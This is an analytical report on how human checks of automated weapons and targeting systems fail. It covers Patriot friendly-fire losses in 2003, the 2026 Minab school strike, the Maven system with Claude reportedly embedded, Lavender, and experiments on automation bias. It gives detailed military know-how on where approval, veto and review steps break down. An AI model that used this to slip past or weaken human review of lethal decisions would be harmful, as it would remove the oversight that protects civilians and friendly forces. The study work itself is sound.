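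The next day, by most accounts, an American F-16 fired on a Patriot battery after the pilot's equipment warned that a radar had locked on to the aircraft. The missile damaged the battery's radar but hurt nobody. The Defense Science Board says only that the pilot's side believed it was attacking an enemy missile system. Here a pilot had to judge a machine's warning about Patriot. The warning was accurate in that a radar was tracking the aircraft, but the radar was friendly.

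### Why the second aircraft was lost

After the Tornado incident, batteries put their launchers on standby. Patriot could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until someone returned a launcher to "ready". Hawley believes commanders wanted a second look before each engagement.

On 2 April, ten days after the Tornado was lost, a Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. According to Hawley's 2017 account, electromagnetic interference between radars had produced a false track of a ballistic missile. The officer directing the battle from battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant the batteries to prepare, but they were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired as soon as it became ready. The officer either didn't know about the mode or forgot it in the rush.

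There was no ballistic missile, but as the Patriot missile neared the supposed target it switched on its own seeker, which found the F/A-18. Hawley's 2007 report gives a slightly different account, in which the system misclassified the aircraft itself as a ballistic missile. The difference matters when designing a check, because if the track was false, the crew had no aircraft on the screen to question, and a working IFF system might not have warned them. Hawley doubts that the crew knew they had fired at an aircraft.

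Learning from the first incident did not prevent the second, for two reasons. First, the faults were different. The Tornado was mistaken for an anti-radiation missile, while in the second incident interference was mistaken for a ballistic missile, so fully correcting the first fault would have left the other in place. Second, although both incidents had a deeper cause in crews' habit of trusting Patriot's classifications, nobody could retrain every crew in ten days.

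The commanders' quick fix added a human step, but the same order now both prepared a launcher and allowed it to fire, so an officer could authorise a shot without realising it. A separate command to fire, or a return to semi-automatic mode, would have avoided this, though either would have slowed the response to a real missile.

An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not aborting the missile in flight. Hawley thought this was unfair, that the board was judging with hindsight, and that the crews had done what the Army had trained them to do.

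After the F/A-18 was lost, the Air Force barred Patriot crews from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. There were no more Patriot launches in that phase of the war, so the rule prevented further mistakes. The Air Force was also lucky that, as Hawley notes, no more ballistic missiles came, because they often leave too little time to ask for permission.

### What Hawley's 18% means

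Patriot made 11 engagements in the campaign, nine against ballistic missiles and two against friendly aircraft. Hawley reports the resulting friendly-fire share of 18%, which prompted the Army's review of human performance. With so few engagements, the underlying rate is very uncertain; its 95% confidence interval is about 2% to 52%.

The 18% figure also doesn't measure the risk to a pilot, because it is a share of the targets Patriot fired at. With two losses in 41,000 sorties, the chance of a flight ending that way was about one in 20,000. The two figures differ so much because friendly flights vastly outnumbered enemy missiles.

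The automatic mode largely succeeded at its main task. The Defense Science Board counted eight of the nine ballistic-missile engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable one, and none of the missiles caused damage or deaths. The Board concluded that a largely automatic procedure would suit a heavy missile attack but was poorly suited to a war with thousands of friendly flights for every enemy missile. It wanted operators to have more control.

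Hawley goes further, arguing that an automated system with a badly trained crew is in practice fully automatic, whatever mode it is set to. People who can't tell when the computer is likely to be wrong have no basis for overruling it, so they approve whatever it recommends. The Army's own board also criticised training for emphasising "rote drills" over judgement. Hawley drew on documents, interviews and observation of crew training. He was not a neutral observer, because he had been warning the Army about automation since 1992, but laboratory experiments also find that people trust automated advice too much.

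The claim explains the Tornado better than the F/A-18. A better-trained crew might have recognised how easily a descending jet could match the criteria, and waited. It might also have known what "ready" would do in automatic mode. But training could not have given either crew a second radar or a working data link. The general who asked Hawley to investigate described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic", and Hawley himself doubts that anyone can be trained well enough to watch a nearly automatic system for hours and then step in at the right moment.

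Later changes helped only partly. The Army added oversight to the chain of command and began teaching crews to question the computer's labels. It also tried a larger command post because it believed two people in a van were no longer enough. But when the Army tested new Patriot software in 2006, Hawley's team still saw frequent simulated shootdowns of friendly aircraft and many of the old training problems. He wrote in 2017 that such mistakes still occurred in tests, particularly when events did not follow the script.

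### Other crews, other checks

On 14 April 1994, two US Air Force F-15s shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people on board. This case involved more human checks than any of the others. It also involved much less time pressure, because the helicopters were not threatening anyone and the fighter pilots could have flown past again for another look.

The fighter pilots' briefing material did not make clear that the helicopters would be in the area. The fighters' IFF signals went unanswered, partly because the helicopter crews were using the wrong code for that zone and partly because of a fault that investigators never fully explained. An American radar aircraft was overhead to control the traffic, and its crew had tracked the helicopters earlier. When the F-15 pilots reported unknown contacts, nobody in that crew told them that the contacts might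 be friendly.

The lead pilot then flew past and identified the helicopters as Soviet-made Hinds, which Iraq operated. The Black Hawks' external fuel tanks made the two types look more alike. He asked his wingman to confirm. The wingman answered "tally two", meaning he saw two helicopters, but the lead pilot took this as agreement that they were Hinds. Each check made the next person more confident, although no check had established what the helicopters were.

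In January 2020, the crew of a mobile Revolutionary Guards launcher in Iran fired two missiles at Ukraine International Airlines flight 752 after it took off from Tehran, shooting it down and killing all 176 people on board. Iran had fired missiles at American forces in Iraq a few hours earlier and expected retaliation, but the crew had a rule that should have stopped it from firing.

Iran's accident investigators reported in 2021 that the crew had moved the launcher and failed to realign it. Its north reference was off by more than 100 degrees, so an airliner leaving the airport seemed to be approaching the city. The operator tried to report the target to the command centre, but the message did not get through. The rules required him to hold fire until the centre gave permission, but he fired without a reply. A Revolutionary Guards commander said the operator had ten seconds to decide.

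This account comes from Iran's investigation of its own forces, and a Canadian government team criticised it for leaving important questions unanswered. If it is right, the rule requiring permission to fire was sound, but nothing in the launcher enforced it. A code lock like those on nuclear weapons would have saved flight 752, but it would also have prevented the crew from firing at a real cruise missile if one had arrived while the link was down.

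USS Gettysburg, another Aegis cruiser, shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea on 22 December 2024. The ship had recently been defending against missiles and drones from the Houthis, the Yemeni armed group. According to the Navy's investigation, released a year later, the ship's crew mistook jets returning to the carrier USS Harry S. Truman for anti-ship missiles. Both aviators ejected and survived. The ship also fired a second missile, which narrowly missed another F/A-18.

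The investigators found faults in the ship's identification and data-sharing systems, and too little joint training with the rest of the carrier's group. They also found that the captain poorly understood what was happening around the ship and that his team did not correct him. They judged that his decision to fire was wrong on the information available. This verdict was harsher than the one on Rogers in 1988, although both captains relied on false information from their control rooms.

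On 2 March 2026, during the war with Iran, US Central Command announced that Kuwaiti air defences had mistakenly shot down three American F-15E fighters and that all six crew members had ejected safely. Some press reports later blamed a Kuwaiti fighter pilot instead of a ground battery. Central Command did not explain in its announcement how the Kuwaitis had identified the aircraft, so it is unclear from the announcement which check failed.

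### Four ways for a check to fail

The nuclear alarms that historians can study all ended harmlessly. Inquiries into air-defence decisions, by contrast, concentrate on cases in which people died or nearly did, and nobody investigates when a crew correctly ignores an airliner. These cases can therefore show how human checks fail, but not how often they work.

| What went wrong with the check | Clearest example |
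|---|---|
| It was absent | The F/A-18 in 2003: no one knowingly approved the shot |
| Somebody bypassed it | Flight 752: the operator fired without permission |
| It relied on the same wrong data | Vincennes: Less approved the shot from the ship's own reports |
| Expectation overrode it | The Black Hawks: the pilots looked at the helicopters and saw Hinds |

Most of the cases fit more than one row. The crew that shot down the Tornado had the computer's label and a missing IFF reply, but this evidence partly overlapped because the computer had used the missing reply to choose the label. The crew had also learned to expect the system to be right. On Vincennes, crew members made false reports because of what they expected to see, and the reports misled everyone who relied on them.

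USS Sides doesn't fit the table well, because its captain checked independently and reached the right answer but had no clear duty to pass it on. The radar aircraft's crew in 1994 likewise had information that could have saved the Black Hawks. A rule that anyone who disagrees with an identification must say so would be easy to introduce, but in a busy battle it would add traffic to radio circuits that are already crowded. On Vincennes, the internal circuits were so heavily used that people struggled to get information across.

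Adding an approver helps only when a check is missing. A check that relies on the wrong data needs another source of data, such as the radar on USS Sides. Where crews are likely to bypass a rule, the equipment can enforce it, but this will sometimes block a shot that the crew needs.

Expectation is the hardest cause to deal with, because better data may not be enough. The F-15 pilots could see the helicopters directly, and the Vincennes crew had one of the best naval radars in the world. Asking a narrower question might have helped. A person told to confirm that an aircraft is hostile will tend to look for signs that it is, whereas someone told to read out its altitude twice, ten seconds apart, has less opportunity to interpret the data to fit their expectations. On Vincennes, two such readings would have shown that the airliner was climbing.

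## How did a school pass the reviews before the Minab strike?

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. American target records still listed the site as part of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps naval base next door. Air-defence crews may have only seconds to question a label, but the American planners who prepared this attack were dealing with buildings that couldn't move.

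Accounts of the death toll differ. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults died. Amnesty International counted 156 dead, including 120 children, according to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* reports more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children. Military Times reports at least 168 dead in total, so the accounts may differ partly because of confusion over whether 168 includes adults.

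The Pentagon has not published its investigation. On 22 November, 72news.ru (2026), a Russian regional news site drawing partly on The Atlantic, reported that the causes of the strike were still not public. Most of what is known about the reviews comes from unnamed people who spoke to CNN or Bloomberg. The Los Angeles Times carried Bloomberg's account. Many outlets have repeated these two accounts, but the repetition adds no evidence.

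### How the record went out of date

Satellite pictures from 2013 show the school building and the base in one compound. By 2016 a fence separated them and the school had its own entrance. Bloomberg analysed commercial pictures and found that builders had finished the dividing walls and entrances by 2017. A picture from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground. The latest reported picture, from December 2025, shows people apparently playing in the yard, according to *知情人士：美袭击伊朗女校因指挥官忽视情报过时警告* (袁, 2026), a summary of CNN's reporting by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua.

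The school was easy to find in other ways too. It had a website and was active on social media, and Reuters found it in a list of Iranian businesses.

One American analyst noticed the changes in 2019, seven years before the strike, and wrote a note about them. The tool the analyst used was not connected to the official target database, so the note never reached the commanders. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, staff reviewed the building several times over the years, but nobody updated its database entry.

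The official database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on people typing in changes. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) is replacing it with a more automated system called MARS, but the work is years behind schedule. At least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to MIDB. Outdated data was a problem beyond Iran. In the mid-2010s, some American target data for Syria was 10 or 20 years old.

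The New York Times reported that the pictures used for the Minab target were seven years old. If so, they dated from about 2019, when the wall, the entrance and the playground were already there. Newer pictures alone might not have prevented the mistake, because somebody also had to check whether the target's label still matched them. A new wall inside a military compound is not surprising, which may be why analysts missed its meaning, but play markings on the ground are harder to explain on a naval base.

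### From a stored record to a missile

The outdated entry went into the Maven Smart System, software that US Central Command (Centcom) used to plan the attack. Maven, made by the American company Palantir Technologies, combines more than 150 sources of data and helps staff choose targets, rank them and match them with weapons. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* explains that users can ask Maven to list targets of a particular kind, such as radar stations or missile batteries, in order of strategic importance.

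Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, runs inside Maven, but reports disagree about how much it did. The Decoder says Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, describes it as a tool for scanning and summarising documents, and says language models are far from able to make targeting decisions. Neither account links Claude to the choice of the school.

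Maven's ranking could make an old mistake more dangerous because it was based on a target's military importance, not on how likely the target's record was to be true. Naval forces of the Revolutionary Guard were high on Centcom's list because they could threaten shipping in the Persian Gulf, so a building recorded as part of one of their bases had a good chance of ranking highly. The Minab site was one of the recommended targets for the first day, according to people involved in the Pentagon investigation.

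The government wanted an overwhelming first blow, and American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. In earlier wars, staff spent hours preparing lists of proposed targets and checking that they served the aims of the operation. People involved in the investigation said Maven reduced much of this work to several minutes. Making lists faster can leave more time for checking, but only if commanders don't use that time to add targets. The officials said that in this case the order for a massive attack left less time to finalise the target lists.

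Analysts did update some records before the war. CNN's sources said they started with missile launchers, aircraft and other mobile targets that could directly threaten American forces. This was reasonable for planning an attack, because a launcher may have moved since the day before. But records of fixed sites can also go out of date, because a building's occupants can change while its coordinates stay correct for decades. The school was among the fixed sites that analysts had largely left unverified, according to Aydogan (2026), in *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran*.

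Iranian authorities reported the first strikes in the area at about 10:45 on a Saturday morning, the start of the Iranian working week. Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* counts at least six precise hits inside the naval compound and a seventh on the school. That pattern fits a plan that treated the school as another building on the base. Bloomberg's sources said two missiles struck the school building and its grounds.

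### What each reviewer could see

Several people usually check a planned target. Former officials told Albergotti that the site would probably have come from a list that the United States had built up over decades and military lawyers had examined. They also said that reviewers would normally recheck each target 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If something looked odd, the reviewers could ask for software to compare old and new satellite pictures in detail. The officials' account describes normal practice and doesn't confirm that anyone took these steps at Minab. The order of the steps was also a weakness, because reviewers had to notice something odd before requesting the comparison, which was the best way to find oddities.

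A lawyer would have learned about the building mainly from the target file. Military experts told Albergotti that the site would have come off the list if the file had identified it as a school. But the file described a military building, so a lawyer would have had no reason to object. Military Times reports that Maven with Claude can also draft legal justifications for strikes. Such a draft would have repeated the file's mistake, although nobody has reported that a lawyer received one for the Minab strike.

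Target vetting, the optional check on the intelligence itself, had a better chance of catching the error. It is still unclear whether anyone asked for it. Centcom reviewed targets before the war, and one former senior intelligence official thought it unthinkable that a commander would skip vetting on the first day of a campaign. If the agencies vetted this site, they missed changes visible in public satellite pictures. The site may instead have gone unvetted because a building listed for many years as part of a Revolutionary Guard base didn't seem risky enough.

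Three people told CNN that the MIDB and MARS databases marked some records on Iran as out of date and in need of review before use. Acting on that warning didn't require anyone to doubt the label. Senior commanders approved strikes on some of those targets anyway, and two of the three people said the commanders did so for "expediency". The White House neither confirmed nor denied this.

A commander can't tell from a warning about age which records are wrong. If hundreds of targets carried the same warning, the one on the school would have looked like all the others. The number of targets with warnings isn't public, but a rough calculation suggests that an initial check of each one was feasible. If 500 records carried a warning and an analyst needed half an hour to compare each one with a recent picture, the work would take 250 hours, or one ten-hour day for 25 analysts. Full vetting would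 take longer, and qualified people were scarce. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who had led the Pentagon's original Project Maven, said that as early as 2017 he could barely find people for targeting jobs.

A civilian-harm team could have checked who lived, worked or studied around the base. The Biden administration built up such teams after a mistaken drone strike in Kabul in 2021. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) describes a 2022 strategy that called for mapping civilians in real time and analysing the risks to them before an attack. About 200 people worked on the programme before Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the staff by about 90%. Centcom's team shrank from ten people to one, although the command later refilled a few posts for the Iran campaign.

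No member of the team reviewed the Minab site. At ten minutes per target, one person would need about 167 hours, or four working weeks, to review 1,000 targets, while ten people could finish in about 17 hours each. Staff cuts were only part of the reason the site wasn't reviewed. The officials involved in the investigation also cited a decision to leave the team out of planning and operations, so even a full team might not have seen the site. Such reviews had become routine but were never mandatory.

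A civilian-harm review would have had a fair chance of exposing the mistake, though it is unclear whether it would have done so. Someone mapping the civilian surroundings of a base would look for schools, and this one was easy to find. The reviewer would also have used evidence that didn't come from the faulty record.

The missile crew had little chance to catch the error at launch. A Tomahawk flies to coordinates that planners have chosen, often hundreds of kilometres away, so the crew can't see signs of a school, such as a playground.

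| Review | Did it take place? | Evidence available to the reviewer | Independent of the old record? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier reviews of the building | Reportedly several times | Not public | Not known |
| Last look, 24 to 48 hours before | Normal practice, but unconfirmed | Target file and satellite pictures | Only if someone compared recent pictures with the label |
| Legal review | Normal practice, but unconfirmed | Target file | No |
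| Target vetting | Unclear | Intelligence agencies' files | Possibly, if it found the 2019 note or used recent pictures |
| Commanders' approval | Yes | Target file, and reportedly a warning about its age | The warning didn't depend on the label, but commanders bypassed it |
| Civilian-harm review | No | Would have used information on civilians nearby | It would have been |

The two reviews best suited to finding new evidence, target vetting and civilian-harm review, were optional. A commander's approval was required, but it relied on a file other people had prepared.

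### Were people or software to blame?

Albergotti's sources, former officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign, blamed human analysts for targeting the school. They said the analysts had built the target list, missed the changes in the satellite pictures and failed to record public information about the school. In the first days after the strike, critics had suspected that AI picked the school, but Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, since an internet search or a closer look at the pictures could have prevented it.

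Good evidence supports most of this account. The site was mislabeled before Maven had a role in the war, and the military mainly used AI recognition for unknown or moving targets, not for buildings already on a list. Military Times cites Pentagon figures in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. Those figures are relevant to tasks like identifying a truck in a drone video, but they don't explain the Minab strike, since the site was already on file.

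The claim that AI would have caught the mistake is weaker, because Maven had the outdated record and still recommended the site. Software might have found the school if someone had set it up to look for contradictions, but analysts might also have found it if someone had asked them to look.

Officials involved in the Pentagon investigation told Bloomberg that some Centcom staff had relied too heavily on Maven, expecting it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. The officials didn't know why the staff expected this. This is automation bias, and users can easily fall into it with a system that combines so many sources, because they may assume that the software has also compared them.

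Palantir replied that it was "not responsible for the underlying data" or for finding flaws in the intelligence, and that nothing showed its software had failed at Minab. Two people familiar with its contracts said that the government had primary responsibility for the quality of the data, and that users often come to understand such tools differently from how the contract describes them. Palantir may well be right about its obligations, but users need to be told what the contract leaves out if it is to protect anyone.

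These two explanations are compatible. People created the wrong record and failed to correct it, and some of the staff who might have questioned it thought the software was checking it. A better database would have removed the first problem, but some staff would still have relied on the software to catch any remaining errors.

Bloomberg's account and CNN's are harder to reconcile, because if the databases already warned that records were out of date, it is unclear why staff needed Maven to flag them. The warnings may not have appeared on the screens that some planners used, leaving them unaware that records were out of date. Or the planners may have seen the warnings and followed commanders who had decided to ignore them. The first would be a fault in how the systems were connected, which new software could fix. In the second case, more warnings wouldn't have helped, because commanders would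 already have decided to accept the risk. The full Pentagon report could settle this by showing what each person saw.

Shanahan, who helped bring AI into American targeting, said there was no excuse for a command that failed to verify its intelligence. He had also warned that people might depend too much on machine outputs and cut short their own review. It may be more useful to ask who had been told to check the label, and with what evidence, than to ask who is to blame. More than 120 House Democrats raised a similar question in March when they asked whether a human had verified the target.

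### The inquiries and the changes since

Bloomberg's sources said that some Pentagon staff knew within hours that the United States was responsible. Within a week, analysts had finished the first two stages of the standard damage assessment, which also pointed to an American strike. One of CNN's sources said of the cause, "It was obviously old info." President Trump nevertheless first suggested that Iran was to blame, and as late as 14 July he said it might never be possible to say what had happened.

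The third stage of the assessment would have examined all the relevant satellite pictures and other intelligence. The DIA normally does this after a notable strike, but nobody had ordered it by early July. Egypt Independent's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026), a reprint of a CNN report, gives two explanations. One source said Centcom had blocked people from looking into the strike. A US official said the separate Pentagon investigation was meant to replace the third stage, because the case needed a body that had played no part in the attack. That is a fair reason to keep the DIA away from the final verdict, since its database was part of the problem, but it doesn't explain why the agency couldn't recheck its other records in the meantime.

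That delay mattered because the war continued. By 11 March Centcom had hit 5,500 targets, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), so it hit roughly four in five of them after the first day. CNN's sources said that interviews with the people involved in the Minab strike could have helped commanders avoid repeating the mistake, but Centcom let only a handful of officers see the interviews.

Investigators sent their findings to Centcom in April. The US official said further delay was necessary because the failures went back years and involved several layers of missteps. In October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that advisers to Hegseth intended to withhold the report until after the elections at the earliest. Officials had by then described it as nearly complete for several months, while the Pentagon said the investigation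 was still going on. A House bill would require the Pentagon to give a congressional committee the report within 30 days of completion, but that deadline would not apply as long as the Pentagon says the work is unfinished.

A United Nations fact-finding mission on Iran found that the United States had not done all it could to check whether the school was a military target, and that this failure "went beyond negligence". It also found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike and another that day in Lamerd, where 22 people died, were war crimes. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* notes that the mission's report is not binding. A White House spokeswoman responded by criticising the UN Human Rights Council, which received the report, and said that only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause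 the Minab school strike*.

The mission's view on verification is easier to assess than its view on war crimes, which depends partly on what particular people knew. Public pictures showed a playground, an American analyst had noted the changes, and the databases reportedly contained warnings that records needed updating. The building couldn't move, so a further check was clearly possible, and planners could have left it for the second day. The best argument against waiting is that it might have given Iran time to strike first, but that applies much more to a missile launcher than to a building on the edge of a naval base.

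Palantir has since given Maven a feature that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies that people may have missed. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that it had already found some anomalies. That shows such a check was technically possible, but not how many errors it misses. Its independence also depends on what it examines. Rereading the same file could reveal an old date, but only a recent picture or an outside source would show that a school had opened. Some targeting experts have proposed automatically comparing targets with public services such as Google Maps and having a person review any mismatch. This would have been a simple and useful check at Minab, though it would do little for places that public maps cover badly.

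In October Centcom held a symposium on reducing civilian harm. In March the Pentagon made Maven an official programme and told every branch of the armed forces to adopt it by September, which means many more people now need to know what Maven doesn't check. The section on current rules covers the revised targeting doctrine and the legal duty to verify targets.

### Kabul, August 2021

The main problem at Minab was a lack of fresh evidence, but the Kabul strike shows that fresh evidence may not be enough. On 29 August 2021, during the withdrawal from Afghanistan, an American drone strike killed ten civilians, seven of them children. Three days earlier, a suicide bomber had killed 13 American service members and about 170 Afghans at Kabul airport, and the American military expected another attack.

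American staff watched the driver of a white Toyota for about eight hours and concluded that he was preparing a bombing. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation. The staff thought the containers he was loading held explosives, but the New York Times later found that they probably held water. The Air Force's inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said, reviewed the strike and blamed mistakes in carrying it out, poor communication and confirmation bias, the tendency to read new evidence as support for existing beliefs. He also found that the video showed a child at the site two minutes before the launch, although the child was easy to miss in real time.

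The people in Kabul had information the Minab reviewers lacked, including live pictures and hours of observation, but they used much of it to support what they already believed. Said's recommendation was to give someone in the strike team the job of challenging the others' assumptions. That might have helped in Kabul, where the evidence was on the screen, but at Minab the challenger would first have needed permission to look beyond the file.

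The Pentagon at first defended the Kabul strike, then admitted the mistake 19 days after it happened. Nearly nine months after the Minab strike, the Pentagon had still not published an explanation.

### The dispute over Lavender

The most widely repeated claim about rushed human review comes from Gaza. In April 2024, the news outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that the Israeli military had used a system called Lavender to identify suspected members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Their sources, six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, said that Lavender marked as many as 37,000 people as suspects early in the war, and that an internal check of a sample had found it wrong about 10% of the time.

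One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before approving it. The officers said reviewers mainly checked whether the person was a man, because the armed groups had no women in their fighting ranks. This check could catch the mistake if Lavender had marked a woman, but not if it had marked a male police officer, a male aid worker or a man who shared a militant's name. If the reported error rate held for all 37,000 people, Lavender would have marked about 3,700 of them wrongly, and most of the men among them would have passed the reviewers' check.

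The Israeli military disputed the account. It said that Lavender was a database for comparing intelligence sources, not a list of people approved for attack, and that analysts had to check independently that each target met the rules. The two sides may be describing different things, since a military can require a full review while some officers under pressure spend 20 seconds on it. The 20-second figure comes from one officer's memory of his own work at one stage of the war, so it is weak evidence for an average across the military. The allegation is still serious, especially as other officers described a similarly brief check.

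If the officers are right, Lavender and Minab were different failures. The reviewers in Gaza would have looked at every name, but their check could catch few of the likely errors. At Minab, the reviews that covered the right questions were missing or unconfirmed. Computer logs of how long officers spent on each file, and how often they rejected one, would do more to settle the dispute than either side's description of the procedure, but the Israeli military has not published them.

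## How well do people check a machine's recommendation in experiments?

Researchers running experiments have the kind of records missing from the dispute over Lavender. They also know the right answers, so they can count how often people accept bad advice and reject good advice. But their participants are mostly students, pilots or members of the public, and mistakes in the experiments don't kill anyone.

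### Cadets and civilians identifying aircraft

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 members of the public who had attended university and were no older than 25. Everyone had to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail.

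After five practice rounds with feedback, each person judged ten aircraft. The last five were harder, with seven seconds instead of ten and one feature completely hidden. People gave an answer, saw advice, and then kept or changed their answer. The advice came from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, the researchers described the source as extensively tested or still in training, and the advice was right or wrong, which made eight conditions. In a ninth condition, people got no advice and no chance to change their answer.

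| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Changed their answer after advice | 6.5% | 11.6% |
| The same, when the adviser was extensively tested | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| The same, when the adviser was still in training | 4.6% | 11.4% |
| Changed a right answer after wrong AI advice (easier rounds, adjusted) | 8.3% | 18.2% |

Participants changed their answers about as often whether the advice came from an algorithm or a person. Cadets did so 6.5% of the time with an algorithm and 6.1% with an analyst, while the public did so 12.1% and 11.1% of the time, respectively. Kahn and colleagues also report higher overall rates, 14% for cadets and 23% for the public, and don't explain the discrepancy. On either count, cadets changed their answers about 60% as often as the public.

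The last row of the table matters most for a human check. The 95% confidence intervals are 4.4% to 12.1% for the cadets and 15.0% to 21.3% for the public, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. The researchers also report lower figures of 3.9% and 9.0%, which are shares of all the easier rounds with AI advice, including those where the advice was right.

But the public did barely better than chance in the practice rounds, while the cadets could do the task. Someone who is guessing has little reason to defend a first answer, so it may be sensible for them to defer to a system that has supposedly been tested extensively, even if it turns out to be wrong. The researchers adjusted for practice scores, age, sex and attitudes to AI, and the gap between the groups remained, but five practice rounds give only a rough measure of skill.

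The table also understates how persuasive the wrong advice was. The 8.3% and 18.2% appear, from the totals, to be shares of all rounds with wrong advice, including those in which the person's first answer was already wrong, so the advice could not overturn a right one. If people's first answers were right as often as during practice, the wrong advice overturned about 11% of the cadets' right answers and 35% of the public's.

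Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI made the cadets more careful. That is possible, but they didn't assign anyone to receive the training, and background in AI didn't predict who followed wrong advice. The cadets may instead have been more skilled or more motivated. The cadets also paid more attention than the public to how well tested the adviser was said to be. That habit would help if the descriptions were accurate, but in this experiment the advisers described as extensively tested were wrong as often as the others.

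The cadets were also not yet officers. They took a median of 12 minutes to answer the survey, for a small amount of course credit, with no commander waiting and no radio traffic. The researchers surveyed the public in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after chatbots had become common. The task tested whether people follow bad advice, but not whether they overlook a threat when the machine gives no warning, which is the other form of automation bias.

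The public group came from a larger survey, reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), in which Horowitz and Kahn gave the same task to about 9,000 adults in nine countries. After adjusting for other factors, they estimated that people with the least familiarity with AI changed their answer 19% of the time when an algorithm advised them. The rate was 29% among people with moderate familiarity and 22% among the most familiar. Horowitz and Kahn compare this pattern to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they know. However, these rates include changes from a wrong answer to a right one, so a higher rate isn't necessarily worse.

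### Approval compared with veto

Requiring a person's approval doesn't always keep that person involved in every decision. Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, had 30 Boeing 757 pilots fly eight descents while responding to instructions from air traffic control. Each descent contained a different conflict, in which either the instruction set incompatible goals or the aircraft's computers carried it out incorrectly. The pilots could refuse what the computers proposed, but they often failed to see the conflict and let the action go ahead, especially under time pressure.

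The pilots were particularly bad at spotting conflicts in how the computers carried out an instruction, and they missed these most often when the computers did more than the pilots expected. For example, a pilot who approves a lower altitude might not notice that the computer will also change the speed. The officer who ordered the Patriot launchers to "ready" in 2003 made a similar mistake. Olson and Sarter blamed poor feedback from the systems and the pilots' difficulty predicting what the automation would do next. Their study had no group with a veto, so it shows that approval can fail, but not that a veto would have worked better.

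Ruff, Narayanan and Draper (2002) compared manual control, approval of the computer's proposals, and a veto over them in a simulation where one operator controlled several drones during a search for targets. According to *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems* (Porat, Oron-Gilad and colleagues, 2016), performance was clearly better with approval than with either alternative. In another simulation, operators supervised four drones that had to destroy a set of targets within a limited time, and those who had only a veto showed signs of automation bias. Operators in that experiment also tended to treat all probabilities alike when the display didn't represent uncertainty visually, so a reviewer who sees only a score such as 0.93 may do the same.

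A veto also creates a problem of timing. Researchers asked working air traffic controllers, pilots and dispatchers to resolve imagined incidents in a future system where controllers would step in only for exceptions. Intervening early appealed to the controllers but was hard to justify, because it would slow traffic and add to their work. If they waited until the need was obvious, they had to take over a situation that was already getting worse. Software that flags exceptions doesn't solve this problem, because its designers have to choose the threshold in advance and usually choose one that triggers too early or too late.

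These results favour approval over a veto when there is time for it. However, they come from simulations of drones and air traffic, and an operator could perform better overall without catching more wrong targets, for example by finding targets quickly while still approving the occasional wrong one.

Systems that need approval for some steps but not others can also cause problems. Porat and colleagues describe a drone simulation by Calhoun and colleagues (2011) in which people assigned sensors to aircraft and planned the aircraft's routes. Participants did better when both tasks had the same level of automation, because they were less likely to lose track of what the computer was doing by itself. This complicates the sensible advice to choose a separate level of automation for each stage of a decision. Designers who follow it need to make it very obvious which steps will wait for a person.

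### When the advice is wrong

Wrong advice can leave people worse off than no advice. In a simulated engine fire in 1992, an automated checklist recommended shutting down the engine that wasn't on fire, and 75% of the pilots using it did so. Only 25% made the same error with a traditional checklist. Both groups had cockpit instruments that contradicted the error, but most pilots with the automated checklist didn't use that evidence.

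The kind of help a machine gives also matters. Crocoll and Coury (1990) had people identify and engage targets in an air-defence task. Some received information about a target's status, while others received a recommendation about what the target was. The machine's mistakes hurt performance more in the group that received recommendations.

Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) extended this to a simulated battlefield. Participants had to find the most dangerous enemy unit on a map and choose a friendly unit to attack it. One version of the software listed the possible pairings with facts such as the distance between the units. The other versions ranked all the pairings, offered the best three, or named only the best one. The software was right 80% or 60% of the time.

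*Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems* (Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo, 2007) describes tests of software that gave people either a plain list of facts or one of three kinds of recommendation, including a single best choice. When the software was right, it made people more accurate, and the single best choice helped most. Recommendations also made decisions significantly faster. When the software was wrong, accuracy fell drastically with all three kinds of recommendation but not with the list of facts.

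Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo argue that a list of facts leaves people to work out the value of each option themselves, whereas a recommendation does this for them and can hide the raw data. People who get recommendations may also stop looking for options the software didn't suggest. The researchers therefore favour heavy automation for gathering and analysing information but only moderate automation for decisions about lethal force, with a person making the final choice.

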